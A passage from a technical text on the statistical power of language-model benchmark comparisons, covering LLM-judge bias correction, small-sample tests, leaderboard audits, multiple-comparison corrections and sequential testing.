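As in the doubly robust estimator, the first term is a prediction and the second corrects it. The correction removes the judge's bias, so the estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor. A refined version multiplies the judge's grades by a weight chosen to make the variance as small as possible, and its variance is

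(σ² / n) × (1 − R² × N / (n + N))

where σ² is the variance of the expert grades and R² is the squared correlation between the judge's grades and the experts'. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, put this variance into the usual power formula. If N is much larger than n, the required number of expert grades falls by about R². A judge with an R² of 0.5 halves it.

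When two models answer the same items, the formula applies to the paired differences, and R² becomes the squared correlation between the judge's differences and the experts' differences. This can be much lower than the R² for single answers. In the running example, suppose the judge misgrades 10% of answers at random, independently for each model. Its R² for single answers is about 0.53 for model A and 0.56 for model B. For the paired differences it is only 0.31, because most differences are zero and the judge can misgrade either answer in a pair. With a large pool of ungraded items, the number of expert-graded items needed for a 3-point gap falls from 1,126 to about 770. Using the single-answer R² would give an estimate of about 500, which is too low.

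Chen and colleagues' case studies show how much the saving varies:

| Task | Best R² | Expert labels, usual method | Expert labels with best predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the shares of two cell types | 0.98 | 785 | 306 |
| Mean blood pressure | 0.26 | 187 | 142 |
| Share of melanomas among skin images | 0.03 | 1,334 | 1,296 |

The saving in the cell-type case is smaller than the 98% given by the rule of thumb because there were only 500 unlabelled cells, so their average is itself uncertain. In the melanoma case, the best model separated melanomas from other images fairly well, ranking a random melanoma above a random benign image 83% of the time. But only 1.8% of the images were melanomas, and R² stays small when the outcome is that rare.

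Chen and colleagues checked the formula by simulation. For a design with a correlation of 0.7 and 80% target power, the usual method needed 197 labels and the refined one 102. In 5,000 simulated studies of each method, the achieved power was 79.7% for the usual method and 81.1% for the refined one, and both tests rejected a true null hypothesis 4.8% of the time. The formula was less accurate in small samples. With 20 labels and a very accurate predictor, it overstated the power by about 10%, and for strongly skewed outcomes it was off by up to 14 points. An analyst who plans to use only a few dozen expert labels should also simulate the power.

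## When power stalls, falls or misleads: small samples, bias and the wrong sample count

In the power formula, power rises as the test set or the true gap between the models grows. This holds only if the observed gap is roughly normally distributed around the true gap and N is the correct sample count. Otherwise, power can stay at zero, fall as the gap grows, or level off well below one, and a test can reject "no difference" almost every time when two models are equally good.

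### Too few discordant items

The exact form of McNemar's test treats each discordant item as the toss of a fair coin. Suppose A and B disagree on five items and A is right on all five. The chance that five tosses all land the same way is

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625

With five discordant items, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0625, so the test never rejects at the 5% level and has zero power, however much better one model is. With six, the smallest p-value is 0.031, and the test rejects only if one model wins all six.

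Some benchmarks are small enough for this to matter. Bowyer and colleagues mention the AIME mathematics competition, with 15 problems, and LiveBench, which averages 55 items per task. If two models disagree on 13% of the items, as in the running example, a 20-item test set has 2.6 discordant items on average and six or more in only 3.7% of samples. The exact test therefore has a power of only 3.7% even if A wins every discordant item, which makes the true gap 13 points.

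### Why power can drop when the sample grows

As the number of discordant items grows beyond five, the power of the exact test rises in jumps and falls between them. In the table, A is assumed to win each discordant item with a probability of 80%.

| Discordant items | Wins needed to reject | False rejections if the models are equal | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | impossible | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 6 | 3.1% | 26% |
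| 7 | 7 | 1.6% | 21% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.8% | 17% |
| 9 | 8 | 3.9% | 44% |
| 10 | 9 | 2.1% | 38% |
| 11 | 10 | 1.2% | 32% |
| 12 | 10 | 3.9% | 56% |

With six to eight items, A has to win all of them, so each extra item lowers power by adding another chance to lose. At nine items, the test can allow one loss and keep its error rate under 5%, so power jumps. The documentation for the statistics package SAS calls this the sawtooth phenomenon. It explains that the actual error rate of a test on counts is below the target by an amount that varies with the sample size, and that a drop in the error rate can reduce power more than the extra data increase it. The same pattern appeared in the simulations of *Fisher exact scanning for dependency* (2016), where the power of Fisher's exact test, which tests whether two classifications are related, oscillated as the sample grew from 50 towards 1,000.

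The sawtooth pattern in power mostly disappears when comparing two models, because the number of discordant items varies between samples and the power for a given N averages over many such numbers. The power lost to the test's low error rate remains. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, computed exact error rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size, accuracy and correlation. The exact test's error rate averaged 0.9% for 10 to 30 pairs and 2.6% for 65 to 100 pairs. These averages are somewhat too low for typical studies, because the grid includes many accuracies close to 0 or 100%. But even at 100 pairs the rate was barely above 3%.

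To reach 80% power at a gap of 25 points, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average, the mid-p McNemar test 43 and the ordinary McNemar test 42. The mid-p test's false-positive rate did not exceed 5% in any combination. The ordinary test's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of them, but was never higher than 5.4%. Fagerland and colleagues recommend never using the exact test, which seems right unless a guaranteed rate of at most 5% is formally required.

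The penalty shrinks with more items but doesn't disappear. In Kotawala's simulations with 500 items and a target power of 80%, the exact test's median power was still 3 points lower than that of the ordinary, mid-p and bootstrap tests. McNemar's test with a continuity correction (a small subtraction meant to imitate the exact test) had the same shortfall. In the least favourable simulated setting, these two conservative tests missed the target by more than 10 points, and the other three missed it by 5 to 6.

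Permutation tests have a sawtooth of their own. To compare A and B this way, the analyst swaps the two models' scores on randomly chosen items, recomputes the gap, and repeats this B times. The p-value is usually

(1 + number of shuffled gaps at least as large as the observed one) / (1 + B)

With 19 shuffles, the test rejects at the 5% level only if no shuffled gap is at least as large as the observed one. The same holds for up to 38 shuffles, but with 39 the test can still reject if one shuffled gap is that large. If 1% of all possible shuffles would give a gap that large, the chance of rejecting is 83% with 19 shuffles, 68% with 38 and 94% with 39. *More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) proves that the power curve has infinitely many such peaks, so adding shuffles one at a time keeps producing small losses in power. The remedy is to choose the number of shuffles, B, so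 that 5% of B + 1 is a whole number, as with 999 or 9,999.

### Normal approximations on small test sets

The usual interval has the opposite fault. If A and B disagree on four of 20 items and A wins all four, the observed gap is 20 points, with a standard error of 8.9 points and an interval from 2 to 38 points. The interval excludes zero, although if the models were equally accurate, one or the other would win all four disagreements one time in eight.

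The interval can also have zero width. A model with a true accuracy of 95% gets all 20 questions right in 36% of samples, and the formula √(p(1 − p)/N) then gives a standard error of zero, as if the accuracy were certainly 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found such cases on a real 20-question test of how well models use software tools. The Wilson interval, an older formula for a single percentage, gives 84% to 100% for a perfect score on 20 questions. In a paired comparison, the interval runs from zero to zero when the models agree on every item, which has a 6% chance with 20 items and 13% discordance.

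Bowyer and colleagues measured how common the problem is by drawing 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and simulating 200 test sets for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. At 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time on small test sets. For paired comparisons, every non-Bayesian method they tried had coverage well below the target on small test sets. They recommend Bayesian intervals, which start by assuming that all accuracies are equally likely and update that assumption with the data.

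This is compatible with the finding of Fagerland and colleagues that the ordinary McNemar test almost keeps its 5% error rate with as few as 10 pairs. Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage over true gaps of all sizes, many of them very large, while the error rate concerns only a true gap of zero. The usual interval also subtracts the square of the observed gap when computing σ_D², which McNemar's test does not do. With 20 items, the interval excludes zero as soon as McNemar's statistic passes 1.80 instead of 1.96. With 1,000 items the difference is negligible.

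In a later study, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) disputes the Bayesian recommendation for paired data. In simulations, the paired Bayesian method deteriorated beyond about 125 items, and an interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage and fewer false rejections. Their method adds two imaginary items, one that only A gets right and one that only B gets right, and applies the usual formula. For the 4–0 split on 20 items, it gives −2 to 39 points, which includes zero. Arawjo also found that no bootstrap interval for paired right-or-wrong scores reached 95% coverage, even at 100 items. Kotawala's bootstrap test was well calibrated at 500 items, so the bootstrap seems to become reliable somewhere between those sizes.

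Small test sets have very little power even when the confidence intervals have correct coverage. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a small language model sorted support tickets into categories under eight different prompts. With intervals widened to allow for the 28 comparisons between prompts, the analysis could rule out the worst prompt in 3% of random draws of 20 tickets and 97% of draws of 80. Part of that increase may come from the set-up, because 80 tickets are two thirds of the 120 that define the right answer. An analyst who picked the prompt with the highest score on 20 tickets would have chosen a suboptimal one 43% of the time.

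The approximation is also limited for scores that are not averages over items. One example is the F1 score, a ratio of counts that combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 were too narrow in small samples.

### When a larger gap gives a smaller test statistic

Analysts sometimes measure the difference between two models in odds instead of percentage points, usually because they fit a logistic regression to account for other features of the items. Among the discordant items, the odds in A's favour are the number A wins divided by the number B wins. The hypothesis of no difference is that the odds are 1, so their logarithm is zero. The standard error of the log-odds is

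√(1 / A's wins + 1 / B's wins)

The interval is the log-odds plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and it excludes zero when their ratio, the test statistic, exceeds 1.96. For 100 discordant items the calculation gives:

| A's wins | Log-odds | Standard error | Test statistic (log-odds) | McNemar's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 80 | 1.39 | 0.25 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| 90 | 2.20 | 0.33 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
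| 95 | 2.94 | 0.46 | 6.4 | 9.0 |
| 99 | 4.60 | 1.01 | 4.6 | 9.8 |

The statistic peaks at 92 wins and then falls. Between 90 and 99 wins, the log-odds roughly double, but the standard error triples because B's wins drop from ten to one. By this measure, a 99–1 split is weaker evidence against equality than a 75–25 split, which has a statistic of 4.8.

Statisticians call this the Hauck–Donner effect, after Walter Hauck and Allan Donner, who described it in 1977. They compared two groups of 100, one with 25 successes. As successes in the other group increased, the test statistic rose until about 91 successes, then fell. Yee (2020), in *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests*, traces the effect to the Wald test, which divides an estimate by a standard error computed at that same estimate. Near the edge of the possible values, the standard error can grow faster than the estimate. Standard regression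 software prints Wald tests by default.

With 100 discordant items the effect does no harm in practice, since 4.6 is still far beyond 1.96. It matters when discordant items are few or the significance level is strict. With 16 discordant items and a 1% level, for example, the statistic must exceed 2.58 to reject. A 16–0 split makes the log-odds infinite, and a common remedy is to add half an item to every count. The test then rejects for a 15–1 split, where the statistic is 2.73, but not for a 16–0 split, where it is 2.44. Its power is 37% if A's true chance of winning a discordant item is 95%, and 14% if that chance is 99%. The exact test has 96% power in the first case and over 99.9% in the second.

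The effect occurs only when the difference is large. Yee proves that, for two separate groups, it can't occur unless the log of their odds ratio is at least 2, as with accuracies of 50% and about 88%. For models A and B, at 80% and 77%, the log odds ratio is 0.18. The effect is therefore a risk mainly when one model is nearly perfect, or when the analyst compares a strong model with a weak baseline.

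The running example's interval, for the gap in percentage points, does not have this problem. If the 100 discordant items come from a test set of 1,000, the statistic for the gap rises from 8.3 at a 90–10 split to 10.3 at 99–1, because σ_D shrinks as the gap grows. Analysts who need log-odds can use a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are at the best estimate and at zero. Yee shows that in this setting its statistic can't fall as the estimate moves away from zero. Score tests, such as McNemar's, compute the standard error under the hypothesis of no difference and also avoid the problem.

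### Bias grows more significant with more data

If something other than quality shifts the observed gap by a fixed amount, the power formula still applies, with this bias added to the true gap. When the models are equally good and the bias is 1 point, the test rejects "no difference" as often as it would if the true gap were 1 point. With σ_D at 0.36, that happens in 14% of samples with 1,000 items, 79% with 10,000, and practically all with 100,000. These rejections are all false, and collecting more items makes them more frequent.

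A bias can also hide a real difference. If A is truly 1 point better and the bias favours B by 1 point, the test rejects 5% of the time at any sample size. If the bias is 2 points, the power formula gives the probability of declaring B, the worse model, better.

Automated judges, such as language models that grade essays or translations, are a common source of such bias. Errors that affect both models equally cancel in the difference, so a judge that is equally generous to both does not bias the comparison. But judges are known to prefer longer answers, and some models write more than others. Suppose A and B are each wrong on 20% of the items, and the judge accepts 5% of A's wrong answers because they are long but makes no other mistakes. A then appears to lead by 5% of 20%, or 1 percentage point. With 10,000 items, the comparison would falsely find a difference about four times in five,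 even though the judge grades 99.5% of all answers correctly.

High agreement with human graders is therefore weak protection against false rejections. Arawjo simulated judges with various biases and amounts of noise. For right-or-wrong scores, better agreement lowered the false-rejection rate, but the rate could still be about 37% at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, conventionally called almost perfect agreement. For ratings on a 1-to-5 scale, the rate peaked at agreement between 0.80 and 0.90 and returned to 5% only above 0.99. The power formula suggests that this happens because a noisy judge has a large standard error, which makes the interval wide enough to include the true value despite the bias, while a consistent, slightly biased judge gives a narrow interval around the wrong value.

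Arawjo shows this with real data, although the comparison is between essay topics instead of models. A panel of six language models graded 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English, and the average of the models' grades served as the score. The panel agreed with human raters at a kappa of 0.66, a level researchers often cite as a reason to trust a judge. A test on the panel's scores found a difference between topics with p = 0.00019, while a test on the trained raters' scores gave p = 0.47. The panel had graded one topic 0.15 points too high on average and another 0.06 points too low, and with hundreds of essays those errors were enough to produce a significant result.

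Correcting the panel's scores with prediction-powered inference gave p = 0.31. Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random subsets of 30 human-graded essays per topic, and the test rejected the null hypothesis in 5.0% of them. This is good evidence that the correction works on this data set. The raters' own scores differ slightly between topics, so 5.0% isn't exactly a false-rejection rate.

In a second demonstration, on synthetic data, the judge's bias hid an improvement. New style instructions for an AI job-interview practice tool improved its written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortened it, and the judge gave longer feedback higher scores. On 60 items, the judge's scores showed a difference of −0.08 points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. With 15 human-graded items per version, the corrected estimate was 1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. The correction changed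 the conclusion in about 63% of 60 repetitions.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) gives a larger test, in machine translation. It used six data sets from the field's annual competitions. Every translation in them has a human score, so the true difference between two systems is known. Intervals computed directly from the scores of GEMBA, a judge based on a language model, were very narrow and contained the true difference about 30% of the time. Corrected intervals from the same judge contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human scores alone. Bias also reduced power. With MetricX, a stronger metric, the uncorrected test on 880 translations detected some real differences less often than a test on 80 human-scored ones.

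In simulations with heavy-tailed scores, Gao and colleagues found that the standard corrected test rejected a true null hypothesis too often when few items had human grades, partly because it estimates variances and the judge's weight from those items. A permutation version did not, but it had somewhat lower power and assumes that the differences are symmetric. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per condition and refuses to compute results below 15. The graded items must be a random sample, and they must not have been used to adjust the judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere.

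Once the analyst corrects the scores, the number of human-graded items limits the power. In the running example, the judge that misgrades 10% of answers at random had an R² of 0.31 for the paired differences. With 300 human-graded items and no judge, the power to detect a 3-point gap is 30%. Adding the judge's grades on an unlimited number of further items raises it only to 41%, because the uncertainty about the judge's own error still depends on the 300 human-graded items.

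### Training runs as the sample

When researchers compare two finished models, the right sample count is the number of test items. But they often ask a different question, such as whether a new training method beats an old one. Training starts from random initial weights and takes the examples in a random order, both fixed by a number called the seed, so two runs of the same method with different seeds produce different models with different scores. A claim about the method is about the average over all such runs, and even a very large test set measures only the runs that the researchers made.

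If one method's scores vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of s, and the researchers train each method R times, then

Var(observed gap) = 2s² / R + σ_D² / N

The factor of 2 is there because both methods have seed noise. More items shrink only the second term. Suppose s is 1 point, the true gap between the methods is 3 points, and each method has one run. With unlimited items the standard error is √2, or 1.41 points, so μ is 3 / 1.41 = 2.12 and the power is Φ(2.12 − 1.96), or 56%. With the σ_D of the running example, the power is:

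| Runs per method | 1,000 items | 4,000 items | Unlimited items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 50% | 56% |
| 2 | 51% | 74% | 85% |
| 5 | 64% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 69% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The formula slightly underestimates power when there are several runs per method, because some of the item-level variation is specific to each run and also averages out across runs. In the table, going from 4,000 items to an unlimited number adds 6 points of power with one run per method, and a second run adds 24.

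The table also assumes that the researchers know s. Usually they have to estimate it from the runs, which they can't do with one run per method. With two runs each, the estimate is so rough that a t-test, which allows for this, requires an observed gap of 4.30 estimated standard errors instead of 1.96. With unlimited items, the power at a 3-point gap is then 39% instead of 85%. With three runs each it is 78%, and with five it is 98%. Researchers who have measured s in earlier work on similar models can justify fewer runs, but they are assuming that the new method has the same seed noise.

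Many comparisons leave out seed noise. Arawjo notes that researchers in machine learning have long complained that variance across seeds is underreported. If an analyst trains each method once and builds the usual interval from the item scores, the interval is correct for those two models but too narrow for the two methods. If the methods are equally good and s is 1 point, that interval excludes zero in 22% of experiments with 1,000 items, 63% with 10,000 and 87% with 100,000. As with a biased judge, the rate approaches 100% as the test set grows. A large enough test set will detect the difference between the two trained models, but another pair of seeds might well reverse their order.

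A company choosing between two trained models does not need to consider the number of training runs, because it will deploy those same models. For a laboratory choosing a method for its next model, each training run is one observation. If the laboratory cannot afford even three runs, it can compare the methods on smaller models, using several seeds per method, but the gap between the methods may change with scale.

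## What published benchmarks can detect, with many pairs and repeated looks

Several researchers have applied these power calculations to published benchmarks and found that many leaderboard gaps are smaller than the test sets can reliably detect. Comparing many pairs of models, or checking results as they come in, further raises the number of test items needed.

### Early evidence from GLUE and machine translation

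Card and colleagues, whose simulation recipe the classifier experiments followed, audited research on language processing in 2020. Their main case was GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that researchers then commonly used to compare new models. They collected 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers and set the average improvement on each task beside the minimum detectable effect against the best model of May 2020. Six of the tasks show the pattern:

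| GLUE task | Test items | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Average claimed improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.2 | 3.9 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical improvement was too small to detect reliably. Most of the papers reported no significance test, so Card and colleagues estimated what power such tests would have had. Only 46% of the comparisons reached 80% power. This figure is a prediction because they didn't have most models' item-level answers, so they inferred from ten models how often any two would agree.

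BLEU is a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches a human reference. A typical test set of 2,000 sentences gives about 75% power to detect a 1-point difference in BLEU. This estimate comes from four pairs of English–German systems and may not hold for other languages.

Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. In the running example, with a true gap of 1 point and 1,000 items, the observed gap has to exceed about 2.2 points to be significant. Every significant result in favour of the better model therefore overstates its lead at least twofold. For this reason, Card and colleagues advise scepticism about significant improvements on small test sets.

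### Unresolved gaps on leaderboards

Kotawala calls a gap unresolved when N*, calculated for the observed gap, exceeds the number of items in the benchmark. (Statisticians disagree about some uses of the observed gap in power calculations.) A gap is unresolved if it is less than 2.80 standard errors from zero, but it is significant from 1.96 standard errors. Model A's lead over model B, at 2.64 standard errors, is therefore significant but unresolved. An unresolved gap may well be real, but the benchmark would miss a true gap of that size more than 20% of the time. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses the term in a weaker sense, counting a ranking of two models as resolved when the interval for their difference, widened to cover all the pairs under study, excludes zero.

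Kotawala's first audit used the original version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. He took five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared all ten pairs on each of four tasks, 40 comparisons in total. Eleven were unresolved:

| Observed gap | Comparisons | Unresolved | Median N* as a multiple of the benchmark's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1 point | 3 | 3 | 94 |
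| 1 to 2 points | 4 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 5 to 15 points | 17 | 0 | 0.15 |
| over 15 points | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |

N* is an estimate. Kotawala redrew the items, as he had to check that N* items give about 80% power, and found four of the seven closest comparisons clearly unresolved. For the other three, the plausible range of N* included the benchmark's actual size.

His second audit covered the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 items. Four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the ranking were unresolved, all of them below 0.9 points. The gap between ranks 8 and 9, one of these four, is significant by an ordinary test (p = 0.007) but narrowly misses Kotawala's criterion, with an N* of 13,086.

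The result was similar for newer models. In May 2026 Kotawala tested GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick on 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions. One of the three gaps between models adjacent in the ranking, 2.8 points, was unresolved. He had to drop every question on which any model returned an error, which left 1,350. If errors are more common on hard questions, those 1,350 are not a random sample of the original 3,000.

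Gaps between neighbours are much smaller on a leaderboard with hundreds of models. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined 394 gaps between neighbouring ranks on the first Open LLM Leaderboard. Only three passed a one-sided test at the 5% level, even without correction for the number of tests. The median gap was 0.17 standard errors.

The leaderboard is less precise than its 28,659 items suggest, because it ranks models by the plain average of six benchmark accuracies, and the smallest benchmarks add the most noise to that average. Yang and Chen give the example of a group of related models scored on two of the six, GSM8K (1,319 school maths problems) and MMLU (14,042 exam questions). GSM8K supplied 9% of these items but 91% of the variance in the average.

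### Safety benchmarks and rare failures

Safety tests are also limited by the rarity of the events they count. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight evaluation suites to detect a halving of the harm rate, from 1% of prompts to 0.5%. The power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. For AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, it was 22.6%. On average, the worse model would give about five harmful answers on AdvBench and the better one two or three, and chance alone often produces a difference of that size.

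Kaur finds that 80% power requires 3,679 prompts per model in a one-sided test, or 4,670 in a two-sided one. The number rises in proportion to the rarity of the harm, so the same formula gives about 37,000 prompts per model for detecting a halving from 0.1%.

These figures are for two models that answer separate sets of prompts. If they answer the same prompts and the safer model fails only where the other also fails, about 1,230 prompts are enough for the one-sided test. If their failures are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number of prompts needed. Kaur also assumes the same harm rates for every suite, although XSTest's 250 prompts measure needless refusals and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. The audit therefore shows what test sets of these sizes can detect, not how the suites actually perform.

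Limiting one model's harm rate takes far fewer prompts than comparing two models. A model that answers 1% of prompts harmfully has less than a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers to 299 independent prompts, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many. If a model gives no harmful answers on AdvBench, that is good evidence that its harm rate on such prompts is below 1%, though the suite can't reliably show that one model has half the harm rate of another.

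### Testing many pairs

A leaderboard with ten models has 45 pairs to compare, and at the 5% level a few false findings are likely if the models are about equal. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in a set of tests. In simulations by Mandujano Reyes, with four equally good models and 400 shared questions, at least one of the six pairwise tests rejected 19% of the time. The rate would have been 26% for six independent tests, but each model appears in three of the pairs, so false rejections tend to occur together.

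The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of m pairs at the level α/m. The probability of at least one false rejection is never more than the sum of the probabilities of each, so the family-wise error rate is at most m × α/m = α, whether or not the tests are independent. In Mandujano Reyes's simulations, the correction reduced the rate to 4%.

The price is a loss of power. For 40 pairs, each test uses a level of 0.00125, and the gap must exceed 3.23 standard errors instead of 1.96. The required sample size rises by a factor of

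(3.23 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² = 2.11

For the 3-point gap in the running example, this raises N* from 1,126 to about 2,375 items. With 1,000 items, the power falls from 75% to 28%. N* grows slowly with the number of pairs. It is 1.7 times its uncorrected value for 10 pairs, 2.1 times for 45, and 3.5 times for the 4,950 pairs among 100 models. Model A's lead over model B, with p = 0.008, would remain significant after a correction for the six pairs among four models but not for the ten pairs among five.

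Holm's correction has the same guarantee as Bonferroni's and never rejects fewer hypotheses. The analyst sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. On MMLU-Pro, the gap between ranks 8 and 9 (p = 0.007) fails the Bonferroni threshold for nine pairs, 0.0056. It passes under Holm's correction, because five of the p-values are smaller and its threshold is therefore 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125.

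Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a paper on a software library for such tests, applied Holm's correction to the MMLU scores of nine models in Meta's Llama 3 report. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of 0.8 points over GPT-4o. Only each model's overall accuracy was public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models as if they had answered separate questions. He notes that a paired test could find more of the gaps significant.

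The standard unpaired formula gives uncorrected p-values of 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029 for the three gaps, which are just too large to be significant after Holm's correction. A paired test would probably find all three significant, since a correlation of 0.3 between the models' scores, the low end of the usual range for frontier models, would be enough. The lack of significance is therefore due more to the missing item-level data than to MMLU, although these calculations ignore any clustering of questions by subject, which would widen the intervals.

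### Testing several models together

Mandujano Reyes recommends first testing whether any of the models differ, using a repeated-measures analysis of variance. This test compares the spread between the models' average scores with the variation that remains after removing each question's difficulty. For his six small models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, it gave p = 0.0005, while a version that ignored which question each score came from gave p = 0.013. The result shows that the six models are not all equal, but finding which ones differ requires pairwise tests with a correction. Five of the 15 pairs were significant before correction and three after.

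For the third of these pairs, a statistical model that also allowed for the grouping of questions by subject gave p = 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0033. Mandujano Reyes presents this as an example of how much a borderline claim depends on the method. The pair would have passed under Holm's method, whose cut-off for the third-smallest p-value is 0.0038.

Corrected pairwise tests can also give each model a range of ranks. Its best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) shows that if every pairwise interval contains the true gap, every rank range contains the model's true rank. The benchmark *PerfArena* (2026), which ranks models by the performance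 of the code they write, applies Holm's correction to its 78 pairs and lists as "tied leaders" all models that no other model significantly beats. One of its competitions has only ten problems, which leaves the tests little power, so a long list of tied leaders there would not show that the models are equal.

### The winner's score

The top score on a leaderboard is usually higher than the model's true accuracy, because ranking first depends partly on luck with the questions. Suppose ten models all have a true accuracy of 80% and answer the same 1,000 questions, with the correlation of 0.62 from the running example. On average, the best observed score will be about 81.2%.

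Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this inflation for 14 benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, they drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and ranked all 173 models again on that sample. They then measured how far the new winner's score exceeded its score on the full set, averaged this over 5,000 draws, and scaled it to 500 tasks. The two tied leaders scored 79.2%, and the estimated inflation was 0.9 points. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

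They checked the method by ranking the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.4 to 0.7 points. They also placed 13 of the 173 models in the leading tier of SWE-bench Verified. That grouping relies on overlapping 80% ranges of ranks and does not control the family-wise error rate, so a corrected pairwise test might put a different number of models in the tier.

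Private testing has a similar effect. Yang and Chen cite a finding that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a public voting platform before releasing the best one. Doing this on a benchmark inflates the winning variant's lead over a competitor by an amount that depends on how similar the variants are. The leading model on the first Open LLM Leaderboard was 2.61 standard errors ahead of the next. If it had been the best of 27 variants, its lead would remain significant only if each pair of variants had scores with a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for estimation error. Outsiders can't check this because they don't see the losing variants.

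### Looking at the results as they arrive

An ordinary 95% interval reaches its stated coverage only if the analyst fixes the number of items in advance and looks once. But many evaluators check the standings after each batch and stop when the ranking looks clear. Each look is another opportunity for the interval to exclude zero by chance. If two models are equally good and the analyst looks after 500 and 1,000 items, the chance of at least one false rejection is about 8%. With ten evenly spaced looks, it is about 19%. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) reports simulations in which an analyst runs a test at the 10% level after every observation. By the 500th observation, the analyst has falsely rejected in 70% of the simulations.

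The problem is worse with many models. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulates 200 looks at six equally accurate models. Standard methods for rank intervals, with a nominal error rate of 5%, produced at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) defines a 95% confidence sequence as a series of intervals, one computed after each test item, with at least a 95% chance that every interval contains the true value. The analyst can therefore check the results after each item and stop at any time, for any reason. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones, but they shrink to zero width at nearly the same rate, so power still tends to one as the test set grows.

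One way to build such a test is to imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit and stakes 12% of the current capital on each item, betting that model A will outscore model B. Each item that only A gets right multiplies the capital by 1.12, each item that only B gets right multiplies it by 0.88, and ties leave it unchanged. If the models are equally good, the bets are fair and the expected capital stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The analyst can therefore check the capital after every item and reject "A is no better than B" as soon as it reaches 20. An analyst who runs a similar bet against every other candidate gap, and keeps the gaps that the test has not rejected, gets a confidence sequence.

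In the running example, 80 wins and 50 losses leave this gambler with 14.5 units. A stake of 25% would have given 32 and a stake of 50% only 0.1. Nobody knows the best stake beforehand, so Khosravi and Huo average five gamblers with stakes from 3% to 50%, which gives about 11. Kotawala's version spreads its bets over many more stakes and on both models, and gives about 3.5. Both averages are below 20, so a lead with p = 0.008 in a single planned test is not enough, after 1,000 items, for an analyst who wants to be free to stop at any time. If the discordant items kept splitting 80 to 50, the five-gambler average would reach 20 after about 1,200 items.

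Kotawala finds that on MMLU-Pro this freedom multiplies the required sample size by 2.15. In his simulations of two pairs of models, the test needed on average between 1.8 and 2.3 times N* items before it rejected. The factor of 2.15 is close to the 2.14 of a Bonferroni correction for 45 pairs only by coincidence.

An analyst who commits to a few looks in advance needs much less extra data. With five evenly spaced looks, a threshold of 2.41 standard errors at each look keeps the overall error rate at 5%, and the largest sample the study might need is about 23% bigger than the sample for a single test.

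Two methods from 2026 correct for many pairs and repeated looks together. Khosravi and Huo start with all possible orderings of the models and discard an ordering when the average capital of the gamblers betting against it reaches 20. They report only what holds in every remaining ordering. In a single look planned for halfway through the items, their method certified about as many differences as the strongest method designed for one look.

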